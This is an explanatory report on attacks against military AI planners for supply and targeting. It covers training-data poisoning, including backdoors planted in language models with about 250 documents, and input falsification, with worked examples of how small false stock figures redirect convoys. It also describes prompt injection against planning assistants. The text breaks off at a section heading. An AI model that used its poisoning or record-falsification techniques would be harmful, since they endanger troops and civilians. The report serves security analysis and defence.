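# Adversarial manipulation of military logistics and targeting planners

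## What do AI planners for supply and targeting do, and what data do they rely on?

An AI planner is software that uses machine learning or a language model to forecast demand, allocate supplies, rank targets or draft plans for a military staff. It is normally one part of a decision support system, the wider platform that gathers data and presents recommendations to the people who decide. The planning staff are the officers and analysts who use the platform's output to prepare supply plans, target lists and orders for a commander. An adversary who can manipulate the recommendations might send ammunition to the wrong brigade, or move the wrong building up a target list, without taking control of any weapon.

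*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support systems of this kind to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards training systems on large collections of data. A trained model is harder for engineers to read and challenge than hand-written rules, and anyone who influences its data has some influence over its behaviour.

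### How a supply request becomes a convoy

The US Army has a four-step process for resupplying an artillery battery that is running low on shells. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws the steps from the Army's field manual on artillery (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). First, planners forecast how much the battery will fire, using the tempo of operations, the planned targets and the enemy situation. Second, the battery files a logistics status report with its stock on hand, its rate of consumption and its expected needs over the next 24 to 72 hours. Third, logistics staff check the reports from subordinate units, find out which supply points hold the shells, and write an ammunition order. Fourth, someone plans the move, which involves trucks, crews, roads, and the agreement of each commander whose ground the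 convoy will cross.

Much of this coordination still happens by voice, email and chat, with figures kept in spreadsheets and slides. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the status reports have "a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate". Such gaps and errors would help an adversary, because nobody would investigate a planted figure unless it looked stranger than the honest mistakes around it.

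Military Times' *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026) reports, citing an Army journal article, that lower-level ammunition forecasts often rest on assumptions and past trends, and that changes to training schedules may not reach the other systems in time. The Army has hired a subsidiary of Palantir, an American data-software company, to replace nine ammunition systems with one, and development will take 12 months. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for all the services, is attempting something similar on a larger scale. It handles roughly 13 billion transactions, and its chief information officer, quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), described the aim of a single authoritative source of data, which software could use to predict shortages early. Some weapon parts take two to five years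 to buy and deliver, so the effects of a bad forecast may not appear for years.

A single data source keeps offices from working with conflicting records, but it also removes the second copy that might have exposed a false entry.

### How a sighting becomes a target

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an illustrative case in which analysts ask a system to find targets in an area. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. It gives the analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources, and an estimate of harm to surrounding civilians and buildings. One analyst picks a target and requests strike options, which pair available aircraft or launchers with munitions. A commander and a military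 lawyer weigh the result before any strike.

If aircraft will carry out the strike, the target enters a 72-hour planning cycle, whose stages Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe from joint doctrine. Headquarters issues objectives during the first 12 hours. Between 60 and 36 hours before execution, staffs develop, nominate and prioritise targets, and the list is then locked. Specialists produce a master attack plan by matching weapons to targets and aircraft to weapons, and adding escorts, tankers and crews. The air tasking order is built from that plan and gives every sortie in a 24-hour period its target, time, callsign and refuelling arrangements. Damage assessments and mission reports inform the next target list.

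Staffs have recently done most of the target nomination and ranking in Excel and PowerPoint. The CSET study warns that when someone moves a target to the no-strike list, another headquarters working from yesterday's copy may still treat it as a valid target. Ground artillery targeting is more automated. Once a human approves a target in the Army's main platform, the software sends the target data and the fire order directly to the artillery's command system. Nobody retypes the coordinates, which prevents typing mistakes but also removes an opportunity for a person to look at them.

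### Forecasters, optimisers and language models

To train a supply forecasting model, a developer takes records of past conditions x (season, tempo, number of vehicles) and outcomes y (rounds fired, parts used) and adjusts the model's parameters θ to bring its predictions f(x; θ) as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, for instance by minimising the sum of (y − f(x; θ))². In use, the parameters stay fixed and the model predicts y from current conditions. Image classifiers work on the same principle, with images as x and labels such as "tank" or "truck" as y. Supply forecasters use consumption histories and stock reports, while classifiers use drone video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds.

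Optimisers need not learn anything. They search for the best allocation under stated limits, and a simple version of the supply problem fits on a line:

minimise Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ sᵢ and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≥ dⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the quantity that depot i sends to unit j, cᵢⱼ the cost or danger of that route, sᵢ the depot's stock and dⱼ the unit's demand. Parcel companies solve much larger problems of this kind, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that the same methods suit the allocation of aircraft to targets. The program takes c, s and d as given, so a false stock figure can produce a plan that is mathematically optimal but sends trucks to an empty depot. If the demand figures come from a forecasting model, the program uses that model's errors as if they were correct data.

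Language-model assistants summarise and draft documents. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the assistants then work from what the user types and any documents the software supplies. Many use retrieval, in which the software fetches documents at the time of a query so that the model can base its answer on them. A planning staff might give such an assistant intelligence reports, orders, situation reports and web pages and ask for a two-page brief. Wood and colleagues write only that language models "are advertised" to produce clear briefings, and they complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

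Real platforms combine all of these. Palantir says its MetaConstellation draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification broadcasts and social media, analyzes the data with image and text models, and lets users ask questions in plain English.

### What is in service in 2026

The Maven Smart System is the best-known American example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon approved in April 2017 to find objects in drone footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Even after improvements, according to the review, its detections were wrong more than half the time. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Palantir's platform for targeting in 2020. During the war in Ukraine, the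 corps used Maven to pass Ukrainian forces as many as 267 potential targets in one day.

The most quoted figure comes from the same corps, where a team of 20 in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace it to an analysis by their own centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The figure compares staff numbers and doesn't show whether the two teams' target lists were equally good, and much besides Maven changed in those two decades. The reduction in staff matters for manipulation because it means far fewer people look at each record.

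Officials have since given much larger numbers. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put Maven's users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. It also reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) adds that the system handles about 6 million pages of text a day, according to officials, and that Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application. These figures all measure volume, not how often Maven's recommendations were right.

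Supply lags well behind targeting. Stanley told the same conference that the department is "not good at" understanding its whole data architecture or linking supply-chain and logistics workflows to procurement. The ammunition and air-tasking tools in the CSET study are also proposals, though parts of them may be in development.

The deputy defense secretary also ordered in a March 2026 memo that Maven become a permanent program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official said the platform could then, in theory, be used to command strikes, whereas until now it has produced targets for humans to review elsewhere. NATO bought a version in 2025, and Poland has agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for one that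 will serve its entire armed forces, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*.

It is less clear how much of Maven's work a language model does. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helps prioritise potential targets inside Maven. But an unnamed source with direct knowledge told CBS News, for *How the military is using AI in war*, that Claude mainly sifts and summarises intelligence reports and that humans drive the targeting. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since which report analysts see first already affects which targets they nominate. In March 2026, after a dispute over the terms of use, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within six months.

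GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a general chat service for the whole department. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and has since added ChatGPT and Grok. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official article by Lopez, lists planning and logistics among the unclassified work that the ChatGPT version supports. The department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million when Fortune (2026) covered that expansion. By late September, a senior official was claiming more than 2 million users in a single week, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Users can upload files, have the model retrieve passages from them, have it base answers on web pages, and keep their chat histories. CDO Magazine (2026) reported official counts from May of 6.9 million uploaded documents and more than 870,000 sessions with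 AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps for a user.

### Machine plans against human plans

Tools that draft whole courses of action, the military term for candidate plans, are still experimental. The US Air Force ran a series of trials in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second trial, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that picks the best available weapon for an identified target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than human-only teams, and was "on par" with humans in accuracy.

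Major General Robert Claude was blunter with reporters. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the software had produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while people made three in about 16 minutes, but its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The faults were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. His comment doesn't contradict the "on par" assessment, given how people did in the next trial.

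Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that human teams in an Air Force experiment took around 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 percent of which were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. This compares the best tool with the typical human team. The human participants, mostly trained in air operations, also had only an hour to solve unfamiliar problems across several domains, using unclassified substitutes for their usual data. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026).

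He also attributed the 97 percent result to the winning company having normalised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative documents before the test began. The result therefore shows what such a tool can do with about 20 pages of clean, truthful briefing material. In the Air Force's description, neither trial included an opponent who tampered with those pages.

### Data integrity and the three routes of attack

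Data have integrity if nobody has altered them without authority. They can still be wrong or misleading, for example if a sergeant miscounts pallets or a satellite photographs a plywood tank.

In data poisoning, an adversary deliberately corrupts the data used to train or update a model, which changes θ in the notation above. One form plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that backdoors can survive standard safety measures. The attacker needs early access to public material that a developer will collect, to a supplier of labelled images, or to the records used in a forecaster's periodic updates. The attacker doesn't need to see the finished model but must know roughly what data goes into it, and may never learn whether the attempt worked. To use a backdoor, the attacker also needs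 a way to get the trigger into the model's input later.

In input manipulation, the attacker falsifies the data a model receives in use, changing the input x but not the model's parameters θ. The access required varies enormously. Altering a stock report requires an account on the records system or leverage over someone who has one, whereas setting up a decoy under a satellite's path doesn't require a computer. The attacker must know which observations influence the model's output and what values would be believable.

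Interface exploitation misuses the documents, connected tools, permissions or displays through which people and other software exchange information with a planner. With language models, the main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker may need only to get one document into a collection the assistant searches, and may need little knowledge of the model. The possible damage depends on what the assistant has permission to do. An assistant that only drafts text can mislead its readers, and one connected to an ordering system could also place an order.

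Classified networks make manipulation harder, though perhaps by less than one would hope. The CSET study lists social media feeds, internet material and commercially bought information among a decision support system's inputs, so a falsehood published openly can reach the system without anyone breaking into the network. Access is also widening. Until October 2026, the Marine Corps licence covered Maven only for certain commands and only on the military's Secret-level network. Terrill reports that it now covers every command, over any applicable network.

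| Route | Point of entry | Possible effect on a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Consumption histories, labelled images, public text | Forecasts for one item run low; the classifier misses one type of vehicle, perhaps only when a trigger is present |
| Inputs | Stock reports, sensor feeds, intelligence reports, open sources | Shells go to a unit that has plenty; a decoy outranks a real launcher |
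| Interfaces | Uploaded or retrieved documents, connected tools, user accounts, displays | A summary omits a warning; a draft order carries the wrong quantity; staff see an outdated list |

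## How can corrupted training data change what a planner recommends?

Training fits a forecaster's parameters θ to past records and treats false records the same as true ones. An adversary who can add or change some of those records therefore has some control over θ, and over every forecast the model makes until somebody retrains it. The number of records the adversary must corrupt depends heavily on what they want the model to get wrong.

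### One optimisation inside another

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, wrote the attacker's problem in two levels:

choose P to maximise W(T, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the set of honest training records, and P is the set that the attacker supplies. L is the developer's measure of error, such as the sum of squared errors, and θ* is the model the developer gets after training on D and P together. W is the attacker's score on a set of test cases T. The developer picks the model that best fits the data, but the attacker has chosen part of that data so that the best-fitting model makes the desired mistakes. The developer can therefore do everything correctly and still end up with a bad model. Choosing the false records is difficult because the attacker cannot judge any of them alone, since each one's effect depends on how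 the whole model shifts after training.

Corrupted training records can change a model's forecasts more when they describe extreme conditions. Suppose a simple model predicts the shells a battery will fire in a day as θ times the day's tempo, and is fitted by least squares to 90 quiet days (tempo 1, 100 shells each) and 10 heavy days (tempo 4, 400 shells each). The fit gives θ = 100, so the model forecasts 400 shells for a heavy day. Adding ten false records of quiet days with only 25 shells each would lower that forecast to about 388. Adding ten false records of heavy days with only 100 shells each would lower it to about 283, although both sets understate consumption by three quarters, because extreme conditions have more leverage in a least-squares fit. Heavy days are rare in most armies' records, so they deserve more checking than their number suggests.

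The errors that the attacker counts in W determine the kind of damage. If W counts errors on every test case, the model gets worse overall, and routine testing has a good chance of exposing the problem. In a targeted attack, W counts only particular errors, such as those in the forecast for one type of gun barrel, and the attacker tries to leave the other forecasts unchanged. With a backdoor, W counts only errors on inputs that contain the trigger, so testers who don't know the trigger will see a model that seems to work normally.

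*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes an image's label (a tank becomes a "truck"), from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker leaves the correct label and subtly alters the image so that the model learns the wrong lesson from it. Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because the alteration has to work without people noticing it, but a reviewer who checks labels will find nothing wrong. A rough equivalent in supply records is a consumption history in which every entry is accurate but most come from quiet weeks. It would pass any test of data integrity and still produce low forecasts.

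### Wrong doses of warfarin

The closest thing to a test on a demand forecaster is an eight-year-old study in which Jagielski and colleagues attacked linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of known facts. They used 1,400 records from each of three datasets, covering house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and made between 4 and 20 percent of the training data false.

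At 20 percent corruption, the warfarin model built with LASSO, a common variant of regression, changed its predicted dose by at least 93 percent for three quarters of the patients, at least 139 percent for half, and at least 359 percent for a tenth. At 8 percent, the predicted dose still changed by 75 percent or more for half of the patients. These were computer predictions, and no patient took a wrong dose.

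The most damaging attack usually required detailed knowledge of the training process. But a far less demanding attack, using only summary statistics of the data and the ability to query the model, was often nearly as damaging. Attacks prepared on a substitute dataset also tended to work about as well on the real one. Keeping consumption records secret therefore offers less protection than it might seem to, at least if the adversary's own army produces similar records.

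Still, the dose figures probably overstate the danger to a supply office. The team tested only attacks that made predictions worse overall, and a logistics officer who saw forecasts double overnight would ask why. An adversary who wanted a shortage to go unnoticed would need a smaller, more selective error. The formula covers that case, but the paper leaves it to future work. The attacks also did less damage on the loan data, which a linear model already fitted badly. Army status reports have a reputation for gaps and mistakes, so they may resemble the loan data more than the dose data. If so, the attacks would do less damage, but the staff would have poor forecasts anyway.

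The same paper proposed a defence called TRIM. It fits the model to a random subset of the records, then measures how far every record lies from the model's predictions, refits the model on the closest ones, and repeats the last two steps until the error stops changing. For the two regression variants the team examined most closely, TRIM kept the error within 1 percent of the unpoisoned model's. Older methods from robust statistics, designed for accidental outliers, sometimes did worse than no defence because the false records resembled the genuine ones.

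Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on the error for plain least squares. If there is one false record for every five honest ones, the best solution to TRIM's problem has an average error at most 1.25 times that of the clean model on a subset containing four fifths of the honest records. The limit doesn't cover the remaining fifth, and a targeted error on one scarce part could easily fall there. The algorithm also may not find the best solution.

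A more practical problem is that TRIM requires the user to enter the expected number of false records, which a supply office would have to guess. If the guess is too high, TRIM discards accurate records, beginning with those furthest from the usual pattern. In a consumption history, those might be the records from the first days of an offensive.

### Tanks that look like trucks

Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried poisoning on software closer to a targeting system. They collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, then tampered with a share of them by adding a small visual patch and changing the labels to "military truck". They used the vehicle images to further train two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, which had already learned from general images. If the attack worked, the detector would associate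 the patch with trucks, and an army could later attach the patch to its tanks so that they would be detected as trucks.

The attack required heavy tampering. With 20 percent of the training images poisoned, the newer detector made the intended mistake at most 10 percent of the time. The highest rate on either detector was 39 percent with 30 percent of the images poisoned, and 52 percent with 40 percent poisoned. In the 40 percent case, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications, fell from 94 to about 72 on clean images, so anyone who tested it on correctly labelled images would have noticed.

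Even the 52 percent figure may overstate the attack's success. The detectors also mistook vehicles for trucks in images without the patch, often at a similar or higher rate, so the team suspects that the wrong labels caused most of the errors and the patch caused few. The attack mostly made the detectors less accurate, with little sign of a dependable backdoor.

The dataset was small, most pictures were taken from the ground, and the team added the patch digitally, so the study doesn't show how well a painted patch would work when viewed from a drone. The original version of the attack succeeded 48.5 and 75.7 percent of the time on two larger civilian datasets, with 30 percent of the data poisoned. Liezenga and colleagues warn that clean-label attacks already need fewer poisoned images against ordinary image classifiers, and that the danger would grow if someone adapted them to detectors.

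### The 250 documents

Experiments on language models gave a very different result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each containing ordinary prose, a trigger phrase and then nonsense. A successfully poisoned model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

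In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Attacks with 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, while attacks with 100 failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text.

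The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among at each step. Text is noticeably worse when perplexity rises by 50, and in the poisoned models it rose by more than 200.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is close to useless for misleading a planning staff. An officer who asks for a two-page brief and receives random characters will throw it away and report a fault. The attack could at most deny the staff their assistant at a bad moment. To misdirect them, the model would have to give fluent, plausible advice that is wrong in a situation the attacker chose, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour might require more data. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and they call earlier findings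 on this inconclusive.

Press accounts have left out some of these limits. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reported that 250 documents could backdoor a language model "of any size", but the study tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters.

Two smaller experiments in the same paper come closer to what a saboteur would want. In one, the team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned samples again determined success, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. A trigger that changes a model's decision but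 leaves its writing fluent is more worrying for a planner than one that makes it produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Wan and others, in which about 100 poisoned examples gave chosen words a negative slant in an older language model.

### Why 40 percent in one study and almost nothing in the other

The two results look contradictory partly because the datasets differ so much in size. Twenty percent of the entire vehicle dataset is only 291 images, so the TNO team planted roughly as many false examples as the language-model team did, but in a far smaller dataset. Still, about 250 examples created a reliable backdoor in the language models, while a similar number achieved a success rate of at most 10 percent in the detector, so the number of false examples can't fully explain the results.

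First, the tasks differ. A trigger phrase appears in exactly the same form each time, and no clean document contradicts what the model learns about it. The patch was partly transparent and covered a small part of the picture. The falsely labelled vehicles also looked just like correctly labelled ones elsewhere in the set, so the detector was trained on contradictory examples of what a tank looks like.

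The attacker's goals also differed in difficulty. Any nonsense from the language models counted as success, whereas the detector had to find an object and assign it one particular wrong class. The language models were trained on poisoned and clean data together, while the detectors had already been trained on clean images before they saw the poisoned ones. The measures aren't comparable either, because one is an average rise in perplexity over 300 prompts and the other is a count of individual misidentifications. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each one matters is unknown.

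A military buyer can at least ask which experiment its software resembles. A classifier that a contractor has fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled vehicles is close to the TNO case, and a simple audit would probably catch this sort of attack. If 20 percent of the images are mislabelled, a second person who checks 50 at random should find about ten errors. A random check is much less likely to catch poisoning in an assistant built on web text. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model would have read about 155 million of them, and a random check of 10,000 would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents.

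### Ways in

Public data are the most accessible target for attackers. Liezenga and colleagues observe that military developers are adopting public image sets and pretrained models because working without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. For text, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 percent of one representative training dataset. That 0.27 percent is well over a thousand times the share that the 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

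Cases in which this has happened to a military are harder to find. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four cases, none of them about a military planner. Two involved hostile tampering. Users deliberately corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, and the Russian-linked Pravda network placed manipulated content in several language editions of Wikipedia. It is unknown whether the Pravda material has changed any trained model, though the same pages can also mislead a chatbot that only retrieves them. The third case concerns how small changes to Wikipedia and to LAION, a public image collection, can enter very large training sets. The fourth is the warfarin study, a laboratory experiment that the memorandum lists under "real-world" cases.

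A defense ministry that adopts a commercial model, as the Pentagon did for GenAI.mil, inherits the effects of the model's training data and whatever filtering the developer did. A backdoor in a base model could pass to every unit that builds on that model and stay dormant until a crisis, although later training on clean data might weaken the backdoor before anyone used it.

Labelling contractors need no technical skill to poison an image set, since assigning labels is their job. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors too, and that an adversary could infiltrate those contractors. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. A few hundred false examples could make up a large part of one contractor's delivery, though they would be a trivial fraction of the web.

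The most likely way to poison a supply forecasting model is probably through its periodic retraining on operational records. Jagielski and colleagues argued in 2018 that regular updates make poisoning easier, because the attacker can add false data as the system runs without needing access to older records. They cite earlier work on "boiling frog" attacks, in which corruptions too small to raise alarm individually accumulate over successive updates.

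Once poisoned, a supply forecasting model could reinforce its own error without further action by the attacker. Consumption records show what a unit fired, which may be less than it needed. If the model forecasts too few shells and the depot sends too few, the battery will fire fewer, and its accurate report will support the low forecast at the next update. Retraining on accurate records, which ought to correct the error, would then help preserve it unless someone also records unmet requests.

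### Poisoning as a weapon

The American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Jensen have examined whether international law permits poisoning the data that China uses to develop AI. In *Attacking Big Data*, written for Articles of War, a military law forum hosted at West Point, they concluded that the law doesn't forbid this in itself. They think poisoning would rarely amount to a use of force, but could count as prohibited intervention if it were meant to coerce China in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. They said they were not advocating such operations.

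In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should corrupt Chinese and Russian military models in peacetime. It would do so under covert-action law, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He argues that poisoning data takes far fewer resources than checking for it, and that an opponent who merely suspects poisoning may go back to slower human methods. He claims only that poisoning makes misidentification statistically more likely. He also expects retaliation, and warns that corrupted data could lead American logistics software to give critical supplies a low priority.

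The main objection to poisoning training data is that nobody can contain the effects. Samuel White of the National University of Singapore argues in Articles of War's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026) that civilian and military developers share and reuse datasets, so corruption meant for a targeting system can reach hospitals or relief agencies, and removing it from a trained model may be impossible. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* likewise warns of economic losses and civilian harm. White adds that the laws of war apply once an armed conflict exists, but poisoning mostly happens long before one. He looks for a basis for restraint in the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that invokes principles of humanity where no specific rule applies, but admits that the orthodox view confines it to armed conflict.

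Conti proposes addressing the danger to civilians with triggers that work only in defined military situations. The experiments give this idea mixed support. In the language-switching test, the models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, so a narrow backdoor seems possible. But the TNO detectors also made the intended mistake on clean images.

Narrow triggers also give little protection to people who live near a misidentified target. Conti concedes that an opponent might keep using a damaged system as long as it still destroyed things, and might blame the United States for the civilians it killed. This weakens his claim that poisoning can respect the distinction between soldiers and civilians, as does the possibility that a model made worse at recognising American tanks may also become worse at recognising buses.

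Escalation is a further risk. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British foreign ministry, examined five scenarios and found that attacks are hard to tell from ordinary malfunctions, which creates opportunities for miscalculation. It recommends that rivals set clear red lines and keep channels open to talk about incidents. A government with a secret poisoning programme would find it hard to use those channels honestly, because the programme depends on the government denying that it exists.

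## How can false records redirect supplies when the model itself is intact?

An adversary without access to the training data can still falsify the records that a trained planner reads every day, such as stock levels, consumption rates or delivery dates. Such input manipulation need not exploit a software flaw. A program that correctly sends shells to whichever unit has the fewest will send them to the wrong unit if false stock figures make that unit appear to have the fewest.

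### One false entry, two units

Suppose a depot has 100 pallets of ammunition to send out. Unit A holds 300 pallets and unit B holds 330, and each uses 100 a day, so A has 3.00 days of supply and B has 3.30. The planner sends the whole load to the unit with the fewest days left, which is A. But if someone falsely records A's daily use as 90, A appears to have 300/90 = 3.33 days, and all 100 pallets go to B.

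The false record only has to put A's use below about 90.9 for the delivery to go to B instead of A. Recording it as 50 would have the same effect as recording it as 90, but would look far more suspicious.

Another rule divides the load in proportion to each unit's shortfall against a five-day target. With true records, A is 200 pallets short and B is 170 short, so A gets 200/370 of the load, or about 54 pallets. With the false entry, A's target drops to 450 pallets and its shortfall to 150, so it gets 150/320 of the load, or about 47 pallets. Under this rule, the false entry reduces A's delivery by about seven pallets instead of 100. The last two columns below show how long each unit's supplies would actually last after the delivery, at 100 pallets a day.

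| Rule | A's recorded daily use | Pallets to A | Pallets to B | A really lasts | B really lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the neediest | 100 (true) | 100 | 0 | 4.0 days | 3.3 days |
| All to the neediest | 90 (false) | 0 | 100 | 3.0 days | 4.3 days |
| Divide by shortfall | 100 (true) | 54 | 46 | 3.5 days | 3.8 days |
| Divide by shortfall | 90 (false) | 47 | 53 | 3.5 days | 3.8 days |

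Rules that divide the load are therefore one candidate defence, though two deliveries usually take more planning and more trucks than one.

The first rule's mistake does little harm to the force as a whole but more to A. With true records, B would run out first, after 3.3 days. The false entry makes A run out first, after 3.0 days, or about seven hours sooner. A loses a full day of ammunition, which would matter most to an adversary who plans to attack it on the fourth day.

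The mistake also tends to correct itself. By the next morning A would hold 200 pallets and B 330, and even with the false consumption rate, the next load would go to A under the rule. One false entry therefore delays A's supplies by one convoy, which matters most if the next convoy is several days away. To exploit this well, the adversary would have to know that two units are nearly tied and roughly when the next convoy will leave. If B had held 400 pallets, the adversary would have had to record A's use as less than 75.

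Recording B's use as 111 would also reverse the order, even if A's entry were correct. A unit that exaggerates its needs as a precaution could do the same damage without hostile intent, and the records would look identical.

### Why the direction of an error matters more than its size

If the records understated both units' daily use by 10 percent, A would appear to have 3.33 days of supply and B 3.67, so A would still get the load under the first rule. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger system. It simulated factories that save money by running hardest when electricity is cheap. A neural network forecasts the next day's 24 hourly prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power. An optimiser then picks the cheapest production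 schedule.

They tampered with the forecaster's inputs in two ways. Write x for the honest inputs, Δx for the false changes, ε for the largest change the attacker allows, and y for the forecast from honest inputs. The first attack tried to make the forecast as wrong as possible:

maximise Σₜ (yₜ − f(x + Δx)ₜ)², subject to ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε

The second tried to bring the forecast close to ŷ = μ − 3(y − μ), where μ is the day's average price. That is an exaggerated mirror image of the day's prices, in which the expensive hours look cheap:

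minimise Σₜ (ŷₜ − f(x + Δx)ₜ)², subject to ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε

On German market data from November 2024, the first attack produced forecast errors two to three times as large as the mirror attack did, but the mirror attack cost the factories far more. The first attack mostly moved the whole price curve up or down, and a factory with a fixed daily output will choose the same hours to run even if every hour looks more expensive.

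In a linear program, such as the problem of supplying several units from several depots, the plans that respect all the limits form a many-sided solid. If there is a single best plan, it is at a corner. False costs change the direction in which the optimiser searches. Small changes leave the best corner the same, but past a critical point the solution jumps to another corner, much as the whole load moved from A to B at 90.9.

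Kortmann and Cramer's overall result is reassuring. They judged that a person looking at the input curves would probably miss changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and under attacks of that size the factories kept about 90 percent of their savings. Flexible scheduling saved a simulated hydrogen plant €896,000 over the month, and the mirror attack at that limit cost it €40,900. At five times the limit, the attack cost the plant €785,500 and turned an aluminium plant's savings into a loss, but the false inputs had obvious jumps in them. The attacker also knew the forecasting model completely, which a real attacker seldom would.

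The reassurance may not extend to an army, because the study adds up money over a month. A factory that overpays on three days can recover on the other 27, but an artillery battery that runs out of shells on one day may not recover. The damage was also uneven, as the attacks on the hydrogen plant changed several on/off decisions on some days and none on others. The researchers based the limit of a tenth of a standard deviation on their own reading of the graphs and did not test it on operators.

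The mirror attack did much less harm in summer, when solar power shapes the daily price curve so strongly that small changes couldn't invert it. Similarly, when one military unit is plainly much worse supplied than the rest, a small falsification won't hide the difference, and the adversary has to wait until the units' needs are more alike.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, also concluded that forecast error is a poor guide to operational damage, though they studied electricity networks and used a backdoor instead of false inputs. They cite several earlier studies in which manipulated forecasts raised the cost of dispatching power. A supply office that tracks average forecast accuracy could therefore miss the errors that misdirect supplies. A forecast that is 10 percent low for every unit would set off an accuracy check without changing the first rule's choice. An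 error of the same size for a single unit might pass the check and send a convoy to the wrong place.

### When the plan cannot be carried out

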